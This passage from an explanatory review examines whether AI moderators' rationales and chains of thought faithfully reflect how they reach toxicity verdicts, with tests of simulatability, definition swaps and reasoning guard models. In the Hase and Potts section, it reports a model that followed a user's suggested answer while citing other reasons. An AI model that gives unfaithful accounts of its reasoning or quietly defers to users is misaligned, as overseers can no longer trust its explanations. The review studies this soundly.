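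The rationales followed the same pattern as before. DeepSeek still missed nine sentences about women and treated the hostility as personal in eight of its rationales. Hy4 did the same for 20 of its 27 remaining misses. The definition may even have added a new excuse, because it covers abuse of a group's members only if they are targeted for belonging to the group. DeepSeek's rationale for the threat to murder "that woman" was that it did not target her for being a member of a protected group, yet DeepSeek flagged the same threat for all six other groups.

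The result was different for immigrants, whom the definition omits. Hy4's gap rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, an increase well outside the margin of error, and its rationale for the new misses was that immigrants were not among the listed groups. The verdicts changed with the prompt, and Hy4 cited the part of the prompt that would explain the change, which is good evidence that it used the list. A stronger test would be to add immigration status to the definition and run the sentences again.

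### Similar words, different verdicts

In their study of reclaimed slurs, Chance and Chang also compared five systems' written reasons with and without definitions. The systems were GPT-4o, Llama 3, Gemma 2, WildChat and Omni-Moderation. Chance and Chang first measured how similar the reasons were using BERTScore, which matches each word in one text to the word closest in meaning in the other.

The average similarity between different models' rationales was 0.915 with the basic prompt and 0.911 with the longer prompt that defined the labels. It exceeded 0.9 for every pair of models, although the models often disagreed about the verdict. Chance and Chang infer that the models give similar accounts of what makes a use reclaimed or derogatory. If so, a moderator could learn little from the rationales about why one model flagged a post and another passed it.

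A BERTScore above 0.9 is less impressive than it sounds. *BERTScore* (2019), the paper that introduced the measure, explains that scores fall within a narrow range in practice, and recommends rescaling them against randomly paired sentences:

rescaled score = (raw score − random baseline) ÷ (1 − random baseline)

*RECOM* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared language models' answers to Reddit questions with people's replies. The raw similarity scores averaged 85% to 87%, only one to three points higher than for answers paired with the wrong questions. If we rescale Chance and Chang's 0.915 so that a baseline of 0.84 counts as zero and a perfect score stays at 1, it becomes 0.075 ÷ 0.16, or about 0.47. That figure is only illustrative, because the baseline depends on the texts and on the model that compares them. The right baseline here would come from rationales for different posts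 about the same slur, which share a subject and a format. If those also scored about 0.91, the similarity would have little to do with the individual posts.

BERTScore can also be high for two explanations that disagree about a post, because a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning. For example, "the context indicates positive intent" and "the context does not indicate positive intent" share nearly all their words but support opposite verdicts.

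The similarity within each model is no more informative. Chance and Chang ran every prompt three times, and Llama 3, WildChat and Gemma 2 gave essentially identical rationales each time. The models were reproducing the same text, so the three runs were not independent attempts, as Chance and Chang recognise.

### Words from the definition on both sides

Next, Chance and Chang used TF-IDF to find the most characteristic words in each set of rationales. TF-IDF scores words higher when they are frequent in a rationale but rare across the others. The longer prompt defined a reclaimed use as an expression of "pride, camaraderie, or in-group identity", and a derogatory use as one that expresses a low opinion or detracts from someone's character.

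These words then dominated the rationales. "Identity" became the top term for reclaimed uses of all three slurs, and "camaraderie" and "pride" also ranked high. Chance and Chang report that none of the definitions' main words were among the top terms before, but their figures show "identity" already there for reclaimed uses of the f-word. A better example is "reclamatory", which is in the longer prompt but not the basic one. It was not among the top terms with the basic prompt, but with the longer prompt it ranked first in rationales for *derogatory* verdicts on the n-word and second for the other two slurs.

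Chance and Chang take this as a sign that the definitions don't separate the two uses and that the models only describe their verdicts in the vocabulary they were given. But a model that did apply the definition would also use its words for both verdicts, writing "this is reclamatory" about some posts and "this is not reclamatory" about others. TF-IDF counts "reclamatory" in both cases and ignores the "not". Chance and Chang acknowledge this limitation for the word "positive", which ranked high in derogatory rationales because the models were denying any positive intent.

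Whether or not this argument holds, the definitions made the models' reasons less specific to each post. With the basic prompt, the models described reclaimed uses of the b-word as affectionate or playful, and they linked the n-word to agency and counterspeech. Some cited emojis or hashtags in the post. With the longer prompt, the reasons for reclaimed uses of all three slurs converged on identity, camaraderie and pride, so a moderator would learn less about the post, though more about the policy. The longer prompt did add one detail, as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 began to use the word "Black" in rationales about the n-word. Some of these patterns rest on very few texts, and one set of Gemma 2's rationales about the n-word contained just three.

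### Repeating a definition or using it

Vocabulary alone can't show whether a model has used a definition, so the test has to include the verdicts. In Chance and Chang's study, the longer prompt did change verdicts, improving them in some models and worsening them in others. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions affect how models justify a decision more than how they make it, but they have no common scale for comparing a change in word frequencies with a change in verdicts. Along with the definitions, the longer prompt included the assumption about the author's group and gave the models a new role as experts in sociolinguistics. Either of these could have changed the verdicts instead.

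A more direct test is to give a model the wrong definitions. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* using HateXplain, whose labels are "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". They tried all six ways of matching the three definitions to the three labels, so in some versions "normal" had the definition of hate speech. They scored the answers against the original human labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

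A model that ignores the definitions should get the same score under all six arrangements. If a model follows the definitions completely and the three labels are equally common, its six scores should average zero, because each of its answers is right under only two of the arrangements. If such a model scored 0.42 with the correct arrangement, its other five scores would average −0.42 ÷ 5, or about −0.08. The last column of the table gives the result of this calculation for each model.

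| Model | Correct definitions | Swapped definitions, average | Expected if the model followed the swaps completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.27 | −0.08 |
| Llama 3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −0.04 |
| Phi-3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.01 |

Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that models generally put the supplied definitions ahead of what they learned in training, but this doesn't seem to hold for hate speech. GPT-4's average with swapped definitions is much closer to 0.42 than to −0.08, so it mostly kept to the usual meanings of the labels. The average for Phi-3, a much smaller model, moved further, but the contradictory instructions may have only confused it. Counting how often each verdict matches the swapped definition would show whether Phi-3 was following the definitions or was confused.

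The same study shows that explanations can improve without the verdicts improving. When GPT-4 received definitions and a few worked examples, the overlap between its explanations and the reference explanations rose from 0.05 to 0.31, but its verdict score fell from 0.33 to 0.30. The examples probably caused the rise in overlap, since definitions alone left it almost unchanged, at 0.04. They may have taught GPT-4 what an explanation in this dataset looks like. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3's overlap fell from 0.31 to 0.04, so the effect isn't general.

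Researchers could run a similar test on reclaimed slurs by swapping the definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" while keeping the role and the assumption about the author fixed. A model would be using the definitions if it labelled a friendly greeting "derogatory" and cited camaraderie as the reason. If it kept its verdicts and called the greeting "reclaimed" because it "expresses a low opinion", it would be repeating the prompt.

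## Are explanations better guides when models reason first or are trained to explain?

A moderator who reads a detector's rationale usually wants to know how the detector will judge the next comment. Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict a model's verdicts on other inputs. The best evidence in favour of models' own explanations comes from tests of simulatability, although the main tests don't use toxicity verdicts.

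### Predicting the next verdict

The imaginary detector from earlier flags every comment containing "clown" and no others. After it flags "Only a clown would vote for you", an observer has to guess whether it will also flag "Only a fool would vote for you" and "We hired a clown for my daughter's party". An observer who reads the explanation "this comment contains the word 'clown'" will get both right, while one who reads "this comment belittles another person" will get both wrong.

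*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a score. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question, and guesses how the first model will answer the similar one. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is

NSG = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

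If the predictor is right 75% of the time without explanations and 82.5% of the time with them, NSG is 0.075 ÷ 0.25, or 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made the predictor less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on seven datasets. In six, the model makes a prediction from a short profile, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. The seventh consists of traffic dilemmas in which either choice kills someone. The researchers paired each profile with another real record, rather than an edited version, that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Five predictor models then guessed the answers for 7,000 pairs of questions.

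Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, for an NSG of 11% to 36.5%. Average NSG varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, which are probably the closest of the seven subjects to judging whether a comment is toxic. Some explanations were badly misleading. All five predictors guessed wrongly after reading 5.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's explanations and 15.1% of those from the smallest Qwen model.

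Hidden social bias does not seem to account for most of the misleading cases. When predicting incomes, models gave misleading explanations more often if the two profiles differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in sex, race or age. Randomness explains some of the remaining errors, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be fully predicted. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of only 77.8%. The measured NSG was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

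### Do models know something about themselves?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one from a model that knows nothing about how the first model reached its answer. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer:

| Family | NSG with the model's own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Second figure as a share of the first |
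|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

Models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, and all the differences were statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about a model that an outsider can't get from its answers. But about nine tenths of the benefit did not depend on such knowledge.

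Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning that some models generate before answering, which they can draw on when they explain themselves. This can't explain all of it, because the Gemma 3 models don't reason first and still had an advantage, though the smallest. A model's general beliefs may also shape both its answers and its explanations. A model that has learned to treat age as the main risk factor for heart disease will tend to react to age and cite it, even without access to how it reached a particular answer. Such explanations would help predict the model's answers, but they wouldn't help with influences outside its stated beliefs, such as the effect of the word "you" on a toxicity verdict.

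### Reasons before or after the answer

A chain of thought might be a better guide than a post-hoc rationale because it can influence the verdict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared the two on yes/no questions that require general knowledge. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered each question with both kinds of explanation. Two other language models then predicted their answers to altered versions of the questions, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" instead of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?"

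| Judge | Gain in accuracy from chains of thought | Gain from post-hoc rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

Reasoning first gave no advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* is consistent with this. Its conclusions held when the predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users, and making models reason harder brought only limited improvement.

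Hong and Roth's gains look much larger than the 3.8 to 10.8 points in the other study, but their judges could decline to guess. On one type of altered question, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without explanations. That is below the 50% expected from random guessing, so refusals presumably counted as errors. Explanations may therefore have made the judges more willing to guess as well as more accurate.

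In a smaller experiment, people also predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately when they could read its explanations. But explanations of factual answers also pass on facts. If GPT-4 gives a cheetah's top speed, a reader can work out the answer about the sports car, regardless of how GPT-4 reached its first answer.

### A good predictor that omits the cause

An explanation can score well and still leave out the cause of every false alarm. Suppose a detector flags hostile comments but also friendly ones that say "you" repeatedly. An observer tries to predict its verdicts on 100 comments and gets 70 right without an explanation. The observer gets 88 right after reading an explanation that says the detector flags hostility. NSG is 18 ÷ 30, or 60%, well above the best result for any real model in the study. The 12 remaining errors are all friendly comments that repeat "you", and the explanation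 doesn't mention that the detector flags these.

The score is high because few of the verdicts depend on "you". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* acknowledges that NSG is an average and may not be enough where the worst cases matter. They do matter to an engineer trying to reduce false alarms. Toxicity adds another difficulty, because an explanation can list the few named features in a patient's profile, but a comment's tone, grammar and form of address have no such labels.

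### Guards that reason over a policy

Some guard models now generate a chain of thought before every verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one that takes a written policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and classifies the text. OpenAI recommends reading the chain of thought "to understand how the model is reaching its decisions".

The technical report, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), is more cautious, warning that chains of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply. When applying several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of texts, compared with 32.5% for the general-purpose model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of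 good examples can still do better. The report gives no false positive rates for these classification tests.

Guards learn to reason in different ways. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner, the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is modelled on, by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. This improves the reasons only where better reasons lead to better verdicts. OpenAI also put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss-safeguard's chains of thought, which at least avoids rewarding reasons for sounding good. GuardReasoner, another open guard, learned from about 127,000 examples, each with a written chain of reasoning and a verdict, so it learned what a good justification looks like as well as which texts to flag.

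Reasoning is slow, so newer guards make it optional. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) describes a reasoning mode for decisions that someone needs to audit. *AdaGuard* (2026) has an adaptive mode that writes out reasons only when the model predicts that a policy will be hard to apply. If the model wrongly flags a comment that it treats as easy, the moderator gets no reasons.

### Does the reasoning change the verdict?

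In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026), Na trained the same small Llama model twice on GuardReasoner's examples, once with the reasoning and once with only the verdicts. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. Na then had a reasoning guard generate new chains of thought for the same texts, and the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of them. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), Na repeated this test on a guard that also processes images. New chains of thought changed 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

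Na concludes that the reasoning may be largely post-hoc, even though it comes before the verdict in the output. The model's internal state fits this view. Na trained a simple classifier to read the verdict from that state at the moment of decision, and the classifier detected the same verdict near the start of the reasoning.

The resampling test can miss cases where the verdict depends on the reasoning. If the guard describes a comment as an insult in every new chain, the verdict will stay the same even if it depends entirely on that description. Supplying a chain that describes the comment as friendly would be a better test. The internal measurement has a similar gap, because a model can lean towards one verdict at the start and still reach another if its reasoning reveals something unexpected.

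Reasoning can also strengthen a false alarm. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) gives one example in which the model's estimated probability that a safe text is "unsafe" rises as it reasons, until it wrongly flags the text. The verdict in this case was not settled at the start. The example fits the paper's broader finding that reasoning improves overall accuracy but can reduce recall when a user tolerates very few false positives.

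Suppose a guard without reasoning scores real violations at about 0.9 and the harmless texts it mistakes for violations at about 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 separates them. If reasoning raises both scores to 0.99, no threshold can remove the false alarms without also losing the real violations. Na likewise found that a small classifier without reasoning had much higher recall than a reasoning guard under a strict limit on the false positive rate. So a reasoning guard with better average accuracy may be the worse choice for a website with few toxic comments, where even a low false positive rate produces many wrong flags.

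### When the reasons and the verdict disagree

Guard models sometimes give a verdict that contradicts their own reasoning. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two such errors: under-enforcement, where the reasoning identifies a harm but the verdict is "safe", and over-enforcement, where the reasoning supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe". A moderator would find over-enforcement easier to catch than other false alarms, because the reasoning contradicts the flag.

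They score a guard's consistency with the help of a judge model:

consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

Policy grounding is how correctly the reasoning applies the policy, decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the reasoning, and λ sets the balance between them. To improve consistency, the researchers had a teacher model write a rationale for each training text and kept only the rationales with high scores. They trained a guard on these rationales, then adjusted it further so that the internal components involved in reasoning and in deciding kept the relationship they have in consistent examples.

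The finished guard made fewer errors of both kinds than one trained on the unfiltered rationales. It has 7 billion parameters and averaged an F1 of 81.6 on users' requests, against 80.8 for the slightly larger GuardReasoner. There is only weak evidence that the internal adjustment made the guard more consistent. Leaving it out lowered the consistency score from 9.39 to 9.11, but the scores for the same untrained model differ by more than that between two of the paper's comparisons (8.02 and 8.39). A rival training method also produced a higher consistency score (9.65, compared with 9.36) but a lower F1 (80.7), so higher consistency doesn't always come with a higher F1.

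A guard can raise a false alarm that is consistent with its reasoning, for example by reasoning that "Yes you are." is a hostile retort and then flagging it. Only the policy grounding score could expose the mistake, and only if the judge model didn't make the same one. The training method also leaves open whether the guard's explanations are faithful. The teacher model was given the correct verdict before it wrote its rationale, so the guard learned to produce, before its own verdict, the kind of text the teacher had written to justify a known verdict.

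### Shuffling the policy and removing clauses

With a written policy, a guard can be tested without judging its reasoning. If the guard really applies the policy, reordering the clauses shouldn't change its verdict, and removing the one clause that a text violates should remove the flag. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran both tests in *LPG*. They compared Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, with and without reasoning. They also tested DynaGuard-8B, a guard that applies custom policies without reasoning first, and GuardReasoner-3B, a guard that reasons first but was trained on fixed categories of harm.

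| Model | Verdicts that stayed the same when the clauses moved | Verdicts on unsafe texts that changed to "safe" without the violated clause |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 80% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 89% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 87% | 36% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 66% | – |

Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B on both tests, which is some of the best evidence that reasoning first can make a verdict depend more on its stated grounds. DynaGuard-8B shows that training on policies doesn't guarantee this. GuardReasoner-3B's verdicts changed the most when the clauses moved, and its average accuracy rose from 61% to 67%. That suggests an unfamiliar format was hurting its performance, so the result is weak evidence about how it reasons in normal use.

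The second test also measures a kind of false alarm, because deleting the violated clause makes the text allowed and any remaining flag wrong. If the percentages cover texts that each model had originally flagged, as seems likely, Qwen3-4B wrongly kept 36% of its flags without reasoning and 18% with it, while DynaGuard-8B kept 64%. These cases are unusually hard because the rules are mostly instructions for chatbots, and a text that breaks one may still look harmful by ordinary standards. Still, a website that decided to permit swearing could run the same test by deleting its profanity clause and counting the remaining flags.

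### Reasoning without words

Generating hundreds of words before each verdict is too slow for a busy website, so some guard models now reason in vectors, the lists of numbers that a model uses internally. Normally, a model turns its internal state into a word and reads that word back in before continuing. In latent reasoning, it feeds the state back in directly, so the reasoning produces no text.

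Li and colleagues' own guard, LPG, uses ten such steps, four for the user's intent and six for the policy, then outputs a verdict with the number of any violated clause, such as "unsafe, policy 3". It averaged 0.7 seconds per text, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. An auditor can test the cited clause number by deleting clause 3 and running the guard again. But on a benchmark that included shuffled policies and deleted clauses, LPG's accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B. Li and colleagues put the uncertainty in such figures at up to 1.3 points either way, so they have not shown that LPG handles these changes better than DynaGuard-8B.

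*REALGUARD* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates the explanation from the decision. It starts from GuardReasoner and replaces the written reasoning with latent steps, one task at a time. The largest version takes fewer than two steps on average and decides in 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.8 for GuardReasoner. Its average F1 is also about one point higher. If someone asks for an explanation, a second, smaller model writes one from the conversation and the guard's internal states. The smaller model learned to do this by imitating shortened versions of GuardReasoner's training rationales.

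A judge model decided whether these explanations were acceptable. Liu and colleagues also tested versions of the second model that received only part of the information. For the largest guard, the results were:

| What the second model received | Explanations judged acceptable |
|---|---|
| Conversation and internal states | 87.7% |
| Conversation only | 83.8% |
| Internal states only | 59.0% |

The second model wrote an acceptable explanation 83.8% of the time without any information about what the guard had done. Acceptability therefore mostly measures plausibility. The internal states added four points, but they also reveal the guard's upcoming verdict, and knowing the verdict alone might explain the improvement. Liu and colleagues recognise that useful explanations need not be causally faithful, and include an example of a fluent explanation for a wrong decision.

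An auditor can still edit the conversation and rerun the guard, because counterfactual edits don't need reasoning text. To test the explanations, they could leave the conversation unchanged and give the second model the guard's internal states from a different conversation. If the explanation stayed the same, it would have come from the text and not from the guard's reasoning.

### Training models to disclose what influenced them

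None of the training methods above rewards a guard for describing the causes of its verdicts. Hase and Potts (2026) made accurate descriptions of causes the goal of training in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They added a cue to a question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, and had the model answer with and without it. A second model, the simulator, read the chain of thought produced with the cue and predicted the model's answer without it. The chain counted as faithful if the prediction was right.

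When a chain failed, the model rewrote it to state the cue's influence openly, with up to ten attempts to pass the simulator's check. Training then made the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely. This rewards the model for mentioning a cue that changed its answer and for not attributing its answer to one that didn't, but it doesn't discourage the model from following cues.

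Hase and Potts measured success with

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false positive rate))

Here, recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and a false positive is an answer that it wrongly attributes to the cue. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b raised recall from 12% to 87%, with a false positive rate below 3%. If that rate were exactly 3% before and after training, G-mean would rise from 0.34 to 0.92. The low initial recall matters for moderation because OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b into the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model. The safeguard model may be better than gpt-oss-120b at disclosing influences, but OpenAI's technical report doesn't include a test of this.

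One question asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested that it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the user but gave reasons other than the user's view. After training, it reasoned that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, stated that it would adjust its answer to match the user's view, and gave the same answer as before. A detector trained this way might still flag a comment because it contains the word "you", but state that this was the reason. An engineer could use that explanation, though it wouldn't help the commenter.

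Asking a model to reason faithfully worked much less well than training it to. On a set of general-knowledge questions, training beat the best prompt by 25 points of G-mean for a large Qwen model. For gpt-oss-120b, training beat every reasoning-effort setting by about 35 points, and more reasoning made almost no difference. The training also carried over to cues the model had not seen before, though it lowered accuracy by one or two points.

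The simulator's accuracy rose by much less, only about two points, when the researchers replaced cues with ordinary variations on a question, such as asking about a different gas or swapping "most" for "least". In two of the four main datasets, even this gain came from the model's answers becoming more predictable, not from better reasoning. Training on cues didn't improve results on ordinary variations. This is a serious limit for toxicity detection, because the influences behind false alarms are part of the comment itself, not a separate, easily named hint.

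The method also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. For the large Qwen model, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. An explanation of a toxicity verdict may need to mention both kinds of influence. In the hate speech about women that Hy4 missed, the word "women" was an influence of the second kind, because it made a flag less likely.

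### How much of this covers false alarms?

The simulatability studies and Hase and Potts's experiments contain no toxicity verdicts. The tests of guards are more relevant, because their benchmarks include harmless texts and some of the harmful ones are toxic. But most of those texts are requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies, and the main results are F1 scores, which combine false alarms and misses. Of these results, only Wang, Chu and colleagues' count of over-enforcement concerns the reasons for wrongly flagged texts, and it covers only flags that the guard's own reasoning contradicts.

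Wang and colleagues have already collected material for a direct test: thousands of short comments that GPT and Llama models wrongly flagged. A predictor could read a model's explanation for one of these flags and guess its verdict on a slightly different comment, such as "Yes they are." instead of "Yes you are." Calculating NSG for the false alarms alone would keep the many easy verdicts from obscuring a failure. The test should also include other models' explanations, because these were nearly as helpful as a model's own on questions about diabetes and salaries.
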